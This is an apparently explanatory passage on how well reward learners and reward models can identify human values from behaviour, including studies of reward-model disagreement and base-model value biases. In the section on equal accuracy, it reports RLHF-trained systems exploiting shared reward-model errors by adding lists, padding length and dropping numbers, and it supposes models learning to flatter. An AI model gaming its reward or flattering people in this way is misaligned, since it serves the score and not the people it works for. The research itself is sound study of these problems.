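A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still rank every policy correctly if it is wrong only about the person's reliability β, because that error just rescales the reward. It can be wrong about much more and still identify the best policies, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in each situation, takes the best actions most often. A customer who picks her favourite 90% of the time, however close the alternatives are, meets this condition, but a woman who prefers salad and gives in to cake three days out of four does not. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no room for either kind of error.

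Even the choice between the two versions of noisy rationality matters. A learner can go wrong if it assumes that the person expects to choose perfectly later on, when she actually allows for her own randomness in those later choices.

Suppose she can go to a café with one dish worth 1, or to a food hall with ten stalls worth 0 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, under the second version the food hall has a value of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 because variety counts as a benefit, so she goes there 79% of the time. A learner that assumes the first version infers that each stall is worth 1.3 more than the café's dish, when it is worth 1 less.

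Errors about the discount or the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error, however small, can put the learned reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, as far apart as the rewards of the learners that disagreed over cake and soup. In the bakery, for example, a learner that believes γ = 0.9 treats the extra 9 and −10 as making no difference, but someone with γ = 0.91 and those extra rewards would lose 0.1 on every visit, and larger potentials would multiply the loss. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no value of γ is exactly right.

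Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1, a woman who values cake 0.01 more than salad chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. The distance between their rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, since potential shaping can make the numbers arbitrarily large. This result seems less worrying than the one about discounts, because a woman this close to indifference loses only 0.01 if she gets the wrong lunch.

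All of these are worst cases. According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) confirmed that a wrong rationality model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also showed that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because that also depends on what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much the agent's past behaviour reveals about what it will do there in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, that the observer can see how well each decision turned out, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it learned.

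The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with the new treatment and half with the old one, a difference equal to 20% of all patients. The AI then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives everyone that blood pressure. For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen how either treatment works at the new pressure. The AI might believe that the new treatment would cure all of them and the old one none, or the reverse. Its estimate of the new treatment's overall lead could therefore be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = 80 percentage points, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

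Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the data and lead to opposite choices. In one, the new treatment cures 80% of patients at the clinic and the old one cures 20%. In the other, the new treatment cures 40% and the old one cures 80%.

Sometimes behaviour does rule out a decision. If 90% of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same lead of 20 points among them, the overall lead would be between 10 and 30 points whatever the results for the unknown 10%. The AI would then certainly choose the new treatment. For changes of this kind, which fix a variable at a given value, the test is exact, meaning that any decision it can't rule out is the best one under some set of beliefs consistent with the data.

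The range depends on what the observer can assume:

| Assumption | Possible lead of the new treatment, in points |
|---|---|
| Beliefs match the training environment exactly | −40 to 80 |
| Beliefs may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −55 to 88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to 82 |
| Something about the patients has changed, but nobody knows how | −100 to 100 |

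In the last row, past behaviour gives no information about the AI's choice. The same is true if the observer knows exactly what changed but nothing about how the AI's own goal relates to recovery. Someone trying to learn a person's values from her behaviour starts out closer to this observer's position than to the first row, because they don't yet know what she wants.

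## Measured differences between reward models trained on the same preferences

A person could work out on paper what the simple learners in the earlier sections would infer. Developers train chatbots using value learners called *reward models*, neural networks that score text by how much people would like it. Nobody can derive what a network with billions of weights will infer, so researchers train several on the same comparisons and measure how much they differ.

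### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model starts as a language model that a developer has *pretrained*, meaning trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Often the developer has also trained it to follow requests, which is called *instruction tuning*. This starting network is called the *base model*. The developer replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and then trains the network on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a person preferred and a response y⁻ that they rejected.

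The usual rationality model is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the canteen formula for noisy rationality, with β = 1 and two responses in place of cake and salad. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of

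−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is the *Bradley-Terry loss*. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. Scoring the preferred response 1 point higher reduces the loss to 0.31, and scoring it 1 point lower raises the loss to 1.31.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding any number C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This is usually harmless, because a chatbot only has to choose between responses to the same prompt. It matters when researchers combine several models by taking the lowest or median score, since a model that adds 100 to every score will never supply the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x,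 y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the two scores towards equal distances on either side of zero, much like the sum-to-zero rule for the bus engines.

The loss also doesn't determine the scores of responses outside the comparisons. This is a far bigger gap, because even a million comparisons include almost none of the responses a chatbot could write. The scores of the rest depend on how the network generalises. That depends partly on the base model, which supplies the features and their scales, as in the example of honesty and politeness.

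Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), training changes the language model so that it tends to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Both methods search for responses with unusually high scores, and such responses are often unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

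### Equal accuracy and different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models differ through chance alone. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text used in training. The researchers then trained each copy as a reward model five times per task, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

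The three tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging replies from a helpful assistant, and judging whether a news summary is faithful to its article. The third task used labels on single examples as training data, so the constant C(x) doesn't arise. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Size of model | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Faithful summaries |
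|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The 25 models are nearly equal in accuracy, but that is weak evidence that they agree. If two models each get 70% of the comparisons right and their errors never overlap, they disagree on 60% of them.

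Given 16 candidate responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, at every model size and for both the Reddit summaries and the helpful replies. This disagreement is less serious than the figure suggests, because two models picking at random would differ 94% of the time, and several candidates may be about equally good.

The scores that the models gave each other's top-rated responses are more informative. Models with the same pretraining seed scored a reward model's top-rated responses lower than it had, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them significantly lower still. Some drop is expected. A response gets a model's top score partly because it is good and partly because that model overrates it. A second model is unlikely to overrate the same response unless the two share errors, and models with the same pretraining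 seed evidently share many. The gap between same-seed and different-seed models also appeared in larger models.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF increased the disagreement between reward models. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries of each Reddit post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed less than pairs with the same one. A developer who checked only test accuracy would not have seen this disagreement.

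The study also shows that reward models can share the same errors. In the human data for helpful replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After RLHF, about half of responses contained one when training used each of three of the five reward models, or the average of all five. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Systems trained to be faithful to an article learned to write short summaries that left out the numbers.

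Averaging reward models generally helped. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choices beat the original system's summaries on 85.3% of posts, as judged by an even larger reward model. An average of five models with the same pretraining seed reached 87.3%, and an average of five with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. But averaging can only cancel errors that the models don't share. Measured differences between reward models also miss shared errors, so they give only a lower limit on how far the models are from what people want.

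### Ten reward heads on one frozen base

If pretraining accounts for much of the disagreement, models that share everything except the last layer should agree closely. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) came close to testing this in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. Then they added nine more output layers, or *heads*, next to the first, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten heads on the same comparisons. The heads gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

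Much of this variation is a constant added to the scores of both responses, which doesn't affect which one is preferred. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, separate the variance in the preferred response's score from the variance in its lead over the rejected one. Scores are on a 1 to 20 scale, and the figures are medians for each prompt type.

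| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On reasoning prompts, the heads typically differ by about 2 points in the score but by only 0.1 in the lead of one response over the other. The lead determines which response ranks higher. On chat prompts, it varies by more than a point. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads can also disagree in the preferences they imply. They may be right, but variance in the lead doesn't establish this, because the ranking is the same whether a head puts the preferred response 2 points ahead or 4.

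What disagreement there is between the heads probably comes more from unfinished training than from ambiguity in the comparisons. With the base frozen, each head is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features, so fitting it is a logistic regression. With 50,000 comparisons, that regression normally has one best solution, and all ten heads would reach it if they trained for long enough. But these heads saw only half the data, in 2,060 small steps. At the learning rate used, that many steps can move each weight by roughly 0.01 or 0.02, which is about the size of the random starting weights in a layer this wide under common settings. The nine added heads must therefore have kept much of their random starts. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and to randomness in training.

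### Love and freedom

Random seeds produce unpredictable disagreements between reward models, but the choice of base model might produce a systematic one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up a 2025 observation by several of the same researchers, who had asked reward models to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

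The new study used ten public reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half of its 54 prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers sorted the answers using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* is about achieving one's own goals, and its list includes "success" and "skills". *Communion* is about relationships, and its list includes "love" and "friends".

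When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than a random rank from the other family about 61% of the time.

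On average, both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The prompts about the worst thing help check whether the scores reflect something like a value. A model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would also score it highly as the worst thing. For agency and communion, the difference between the families reversed on these prompts, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. Christian and colleagues also tried word lists covering five moral concerns, and the difference reversed only for words about care. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between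 families on both the best-thing and worst-thing prompts, so for those the models may just differ in which words they score highly.

Comparing these ten models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because their developers used different data and methods. The models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, and no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models, and then trained their own reward models.

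### The difference between two language models as a reward

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so one can rank words by probability instead of reward. Christian and colleagues did this with a small Gemma and a small Llama, and found the same pattern of agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining, so the pattern existed before anyone had tried to teach the models how to behave.

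They then used a formula from the theory of RLHF to express the difference as a reward. When the penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀ has strength λ, the best policy under a reward r is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt.

So for any two language models that give every answer some probability, there is a reward that would turn one into the other. Inferring that reward is inverse reinforcement learning, with a language model in place of the commuter.

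The formula alone gives misleadingly high scores to words that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a nonsense word a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a word with probabilities of 10% and 50%, it is only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the nonsense word's score to almost zero and the other word's to 0.3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.48. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and those ten words received the highest scores.

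Under the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark, and the second lowest was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap generally widened as the models got larger.

It is striking that these words fall at the extremes of a vocabulary of 85,000 tokens, since nobody had searched for them before the 2025 study. But the 54 prompts are all rewordings of one question and its opposite.

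### Training on identical comparisons

In the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings, using the Bradley-Terry loss. One data set was Skywork, which has about 77,000 comparisons. The others were subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. Skywork and Unified Feedback had no comparisons in common. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to rank the agency and communion words.

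With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps as both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings then settled, and a gap remained for the last 5,500 steps or so.

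The more comparisons the models had, the smaller the gap at the end of training, and about 100,000 or more seemed to be necessary to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. The source of the comparisons made little difference. The extra training steps that came with larger subsets probably don't explain the smaller gap, because on the Skywork data the rankings had stopped changing long before the end.

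The figure of 100,000 comparisons may not be a general threshold. In 2024, Yang and colleagues published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and those built on Gemma still differed strikingly from those built on Llama. Their method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues' method may do the same to a lesser degree, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of additional ones.

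A reward model that Christian and colleagues built on Qwen2.5 3B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, widened. With 106,000 comparisons, the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models had converged, but the Qwen-based one still differed from both.

The experiments trained only one reward model for each combination of base model and data, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between random seeds. Given the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, this is a real weakness, although chance would be unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction in so many runs. All the trained models were also small by 2026 standards.

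### Too little data, or data that cannot settle the question

If the gap between reward models shrinks as they are trained on more comparisons, it is at least partly due to a shortage of data. To distinguish a shortage of data from non-identifiability, researchers would add comparisons of the same kind and check whether the gap approaches zero or levels off above it.

For Llama and Gemma, the gap seems to come from a shortage of preference data. For Qwen, the cause is still unclear, because the one gap that remains at 106,000 comparisons could come from too little data or from a difference that more data would not remove. Training on the full Unified Feedback set could settle this, since it has about 850,000 comparisons, eight times as many as the largest subset in the experiment.

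Asking people directly could settle whether they rate "Freedom" above "Love". Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons among all possible responses to a prompt fix every difference between their scores, leaving only C(x) undetermined. If the true difference between the two answers were 0.5, people would choose the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, and about 70 replies would be enough to distinguish that from indifference. The preference data sets contain hardly any one-word answers to questions like this, so the reward models have to extrapolate from comparisons of ordinary chatbot responses. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, which a better choice of questions removes. But a chatbot will always meet situations that nobody has been asked about, and the base model's leanings shape how the reward model scores them.

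These experiments could not have revealed the deeper ambiguity between wanting the cake and being tempted by it, because all the models that learned from comparisons used the Bradley-Terry loss and so shared one rationality model. If people tend to pick the more flattering of two replies and later wish they hadn't, all these reward models would learn that people want flattery. Small measured differences between reward models are therefore not evidence that human choices determine human values. Measuring the differences caused by this ambiguity would require training reward models with different rationality models on the same comparisons.

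### From different scores to different conduct

Whether a difference in scores changes what a chatbot does depends on how strongly the training optimises the reward. The formula for the best policy implies that the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" are

(the odds before training) × exp[(r(Freedom) − r(Love))/λ].

If the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher and λ is 1, training multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If λ is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 150. The effect of the same small difference in reward can therefore range from barely noticeable to decisive, depending on the chatbot. The formula also shows that a base model can affect the result twice, through the odds before training and through the reward, as happens when a developer builds both the chatbot and the reward model on Llama.

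Christian and colleagues infer that the leanings they found would carry over to chatbots, since a chatbot learns to produce what scores highest, but they didn't train chatbots on these rewards to check. It is also unclear how well the score for a one-word answer predicts the score for a page of advice. They report that the 2025 work found similar patterns in answers of two to nine tokens, and regard this as preliminary evidence that the result generalises.

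Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how trained language models themselves behave. In their test of tact, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The language model picks one of eight replies: four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimate how much weight the model gives to informing the listener, to making her feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

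The experiment covered all eight combinations of two language models, two sets of preferences and two training methods. The models were versions of Qwen and Llama with about 7 billion weights. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which contains judgements by AI systems that emphasise truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements that emphasise being helpful and harmless. The training methods were PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF that uses a separate reward model, and DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

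The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing the listener, while HH-RLHF generally led to more weight on the listener's feelings. Training changed both models, but with the same preferences and method, Qwen still ended up giving more weight to information than Llama did, and less to how the speaker comes across. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the choice of preferences or method.

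There was one exception, in the estimated balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to convey, on a scale where 1 is all honesty. With DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. With PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended near 0.7. Every language model in the PPO runs trained against the same reward model, ArmoRM, which its developers had built on Llama and trained partly on both sets of preferences. Sharing a reward model may have brought the results together on this measure. The other differences remained, and they can't have come from the reward model because every PPO run used the same one.

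The study covers two base models, a single pass through each set of preferences and one narrow kind of conversation. Its estimates of what the language models value are inferred from behaviour and depend on a particular account of how a polite speaker chooses words.

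## Observing people in more situations, and observing more people

Once a learner knows a person's policy, more observations of the same situation can't narrow down her values any further, but observations of a different situation can. In the restaurant example, with β = 1, the pasta was worth 2 to the regular customer and the surprise menu, fish or lamb with equal chance, was worth 1 on average. If f is the value of fish and l the value of lamb, then 0.5f + 0.5l = 1, which many pairs of values satisfy. Suppose the learner also watches her after the restaurant changes supplier, when the surprise menu is fish 90% of the time and she orders the pasta only 20% of the time. The menu must now be worth about 3.4 to her, so 0.9f + 0.1l = 3.4. Only f = 4 and l = −2 satisfy both equations, so the three learners that disagreed about fish and lamb would all have to revise their estimates to these values.

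If the new supplier had also sent half fish and half lamb, watching her for longer would have added nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem about when a second source of data helps. If each source can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't, the two together leave less ambiguity than either does alone. But if one source already distinguishes every pair that the other can, adding the other doesn't help, however much of it there is. Even when combining sources reduces the ambiguity, a lot may remain. For example, if the surprise menu could also be tofu, there would be three unknown values, and the learner would need a third mixture.

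One environment can also be more informative than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds that contain the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first. This is because a person can only reveal how she trades off two features if her possible routes differ in them. For example, if trees and shops are always found on the same streets, her walks can't show which she likes.

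### Choosing what to watch

A learner that can pick the situations can look for the most informative ones. Amin and Singh study this for a person who always does what is best for her, with rewards that depend only on the situation. Suppose she always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like square y, which lies on the way. To find out how much she values y, the learner can add walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away in another direction. If she goes to y and stays there, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 she must value y at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as much as x, because x takes seven steps longer to reach. If she still goes to x when it is 10 steps away and y is 4, she values y at most 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% as much.

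If the learner could build any environment, it would need to observe a person in only a few. It would first find the best and worst situations through a knockout tournament, running many pairs at once and letting her stay in one situation or switch to the other. Then, in every other situation, it would offer her a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and the worst. Each choice would halve the range of odds at which she might find the two options equally good. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error, as a share of the gap between best and worst. For 100 situations and an error of 1%, about 20 experiments are enough, although each has to reveal what she would do in every situation.

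Amin and Singh consider this much power over someone's surroundings unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only place walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, its largest error in estimating a square's value was typically more than 5, even with the best of 100 mazes. After 25 random mazes, the largest error was 0.97. A learner that chose each maze to rule out as many possible rewards as it could reached that level after 16 mazes and got down to 0.27 after 25. The random mazes seemed to stop helping, perhaps because they had already revealed everything such mazes usually reveal.

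Giving demonstrations takes time, so later researchers have tried to reduce the number needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner go through all the available environments to get a reliable first estimate, and then choose the ones that should reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove that the learned reward will work in any environment once there are enough demonstrations, and that its rate of improvement doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

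### Corrections over a series of tasks

An assistant that helps someone through her working day sees her do many tasks, such as fetching coffee, driving to work and talking to colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but she brings some of the same concerns to all of them, such as her health, her finances and her moral principles. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model her reward in each task as the sum of a task reward, which the assistant knows, and a background reward, which is the same in every task and which the assistant has to learn. They assume that she does whatever maximises this sum.

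A known task reward makes the background reward much easier to measure. Suppose a person can either stay in each situation or leave for a reference situation worth 0. If she leaves when staying carries a penalty of 0.5, staying is worth at most 0.5 to her. The assistant can halve the range again with a penalty of 0.25. It can do this for all situations at once, so if background rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to find every one to within 0.001, however many situations there are. The task reward also fixes the unit, which Amin and Singh had to leave open. It also lets the assistant recognise a person who wants nothing, because she would leave any situation to avoid even the smallest penalty.

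Usually, however, the assistant doesn't choose the tasks. In the other half of the paper, tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and the assistant proposes a plan for each. If the plan falls short of her best by more than ε, she shows what she would have done. The assistant keeps a region of possible background rewards and plans as if the truth were at its centre. Each correction shows that the truth lies on one side of a line through the centre, so the assistant discards the other side and continues with the smallest ellipsoid that contains what is left. The number of mistakes can never exceed

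2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε),

where d is one less than the number of situations. For ε = 0.1, this is about 100 mistakes with four situations and about 120,000 with a hundred. These are upper limits, and the assistant may need far fewer corrections. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d·log(1/ε).

The limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the assistant learns her values. If the task is the same every day, the assistant can avoid further mistakes by copying her first demonstration, without learning why she acts as she does. Two assistants could both do this while holding different values. They would disagree only when given a new task, and at least one would have to get that task wrong before she could correct it.

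### Two people with different patience

A learner can also compare people who want the same things but discount the future differently. Earlier, a woman who kept 95% of her dental appointments might have enjoyed going to the dentist, or disliked it and valued healthy teeth. Let u be the value to her of the visit itself, compared with staying at home, and let h be a benefit that comes one step later. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of 95% give

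u + 0.9h = 2.94.

Suppose a second patient has the same values but γ = 0.5, and keeps half of her appointments. Her log-odds are zero, so u + 0.5h = 0. Combining this with the first patient's equation gives h ≈ 7.4 and u ≈ −3.7, so both women dislike the visits and go for the sake of their teeth. If the less patient woman had also kept 95% of her appointments, the learner would have inferred that h = 0 and concluded that both women enjoy going.

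Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general for noisily rational people. As shown earlier, a person's policy and the value V of each situation to her determine her rewards. If two people share the same rewards, the formulas for both must give the same answer. Setting them equal gives, for every situation s and action a,

(1/β)·ln[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = V₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[V₂(s')] − V₁(s) + γ₁·E₁[V₁(s')].

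The learner can observe the left side, and the unknowns are the values of each situation to each person. When the two discount factors, or the two environments, differ enough, these equations determine the rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Two environments are typically enough here because the learner can also infer from noisy choices how strong a preference is, whereas Amin and Singh needed a longer series.

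With limited data, the learner can estimate h more accurately when the patients' discount factors are further apart. If each patient had a thousand appointments, chance would typically put the estimate off by about 0.4. If their discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89 instead, it would be off by about 20, because the learner would have to divide a small difference in behaviour by 0.01.

### A test for whether the variety is enough

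The condition that Cao and colleagues give is hard to check for two particular environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check it by calculation. With |S| situations and two people, the equations above have 2|S| unknown values. The *rank* of a system of equations is the number left after removing, one at a time, any that the rest imply. The rewards are determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

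If the two people live in the same environment and differ only in patience, the test is simpler. In each situation, every action has a list of probabilities for the next situation, and the list for one action can be subtracted from the list for another. The rewards are determined if |S| − 1 of these differences, taken across all situations, are linearly independent.

Suppose that a woman is either at home or in a café, and that she can stay or move. If she is at home, the probabilities that she will next be at home or in the café are (1, 0) if she stays and (0, 1) if she moves. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (1, −1). If she is in the café, the same subtraction gives (−1, 1). This is the first difference with its signs reversed, so there is only one independent difference, which is enough when there are two situations. Watching a patient person and an impatient person move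 between the two places would therefore reveal what both of them want.

Now suppose the situations are a dry day and a wet day, and she can take an umbrella or leave it at home. If 70% of dry days are followed by another dry day, the probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) with or without the umbrella, so the difference is (0, 0). The difference is also (0, 0) on wet days, so the test fails. One learner can conclude that she loves rain and another that she hates it, and both will correctly predict when she takes her umbrella.

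Rolland and colleagues call the weather an *exogenous variable*, one that changes regardless of what anyone does. They prove that with such a variable, observing more people is never enough to determine the rewards, even if those people live in different climates. This often does no harm. An assistant that packs someone's bag doesn't need to know whether she likes rain, but one that books her holiday does. Her own holiday bookings would be evidence of whether she likes rain, because her choice of destination affects the weather she gets.

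A learned reward can be good enough for a new environment without being fully determined, provided that watching another person there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where a random wind pushes the agent about. After the learner had observed four agents in different winds, observing more agents added no information. The rewards were still ambiguous, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal in winds the learner had never seen.

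They also simulated firms that decide how much to invest while their productivity rises and falls by chance. With two firms and 400 situations, the rank was 552, far short of the 799 required. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could find the weights exactly from the same two firms. This assumption supplied the information that the behaviour lacked, and it was true because the researchers had built the simulation that way.

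### When people don't know, or don't want the same things

All these results assume that people know how their environment works. Suppose the regular customer never hears about the change of supplier and goes on ordering pasta 73% of the time, although the surprise menu is now 90% fish. A learner that assumes she knows will infer from 0.5f + 0.5l = 1 and 0.9f + 0.1l = 1 that fish and lamb are both worth 1 to her. But she may love fish and hate lamb. The learner would have left that possibility open before the change, but the extra situation makes it confident in a conclusion that may be wrong.

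The results also require the same reward to apply throughout. The two dental records would look the same if neither woman cared about her teeth, but one enjoyed the visits and the other was indifferent to them. A learner that pooled their records would still conclude that both dislike the dentist and value healthy teeth. The data can reveal such an error when there are more equations than unknowns, because people with different wants will then often produce equations that contradict each other. Cao and colleagues allow for the case in which no shared reward exists. But the dental example has two equations and two unknowns, so some shared reward fits any pair of records.

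Watching one person in several situations avoids the problem of pooling if her tastes stay the same. The learner must also attach the reward to something that means the same in every environment. In the restaurant, that is the fish or the lamb, not the order.

### When the account of planning is wrong

Most of these results assume exponential discounting, with weights of γ^t, but hyperbolic discounting seems to describe people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. In advance, the whole plan is worth

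−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has the membership and is standing in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

Her choice depends on how she deals with this reversal. A *resolute* person keeps to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* person buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. With exponential discounting, preferences never reverse in this way, and the three kinds of planner choose equally good policies.

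A learner therefore can't tell how much a woman who doesn't join the gym values exercise unless it knows what kind of planner she is. She may be sophisticated and value the benefits at 30, or resolute and value them at only 20. Suppose an assistant could buy her a membership with sessions that she can't skip. Judged in advance, the membership would be worth 1 to the sophisticated woman and −1 − 16/2 + 20/3 ≈ −2.3 to the resolute one.

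One more situation would help here. If the gym itself offered a membership with compulsory sessions, the sophisticated woman would buy it and the resolute one wouldn't. So observing people in more situations can help the learner distinguish between planners, as well as between rewards, when it has a short list of planners to choose from.

Without such a list, no amount of variety is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner can output whatever she did in each new environment, so it still fits every record of her behaviour, whichever reward it is paired with. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

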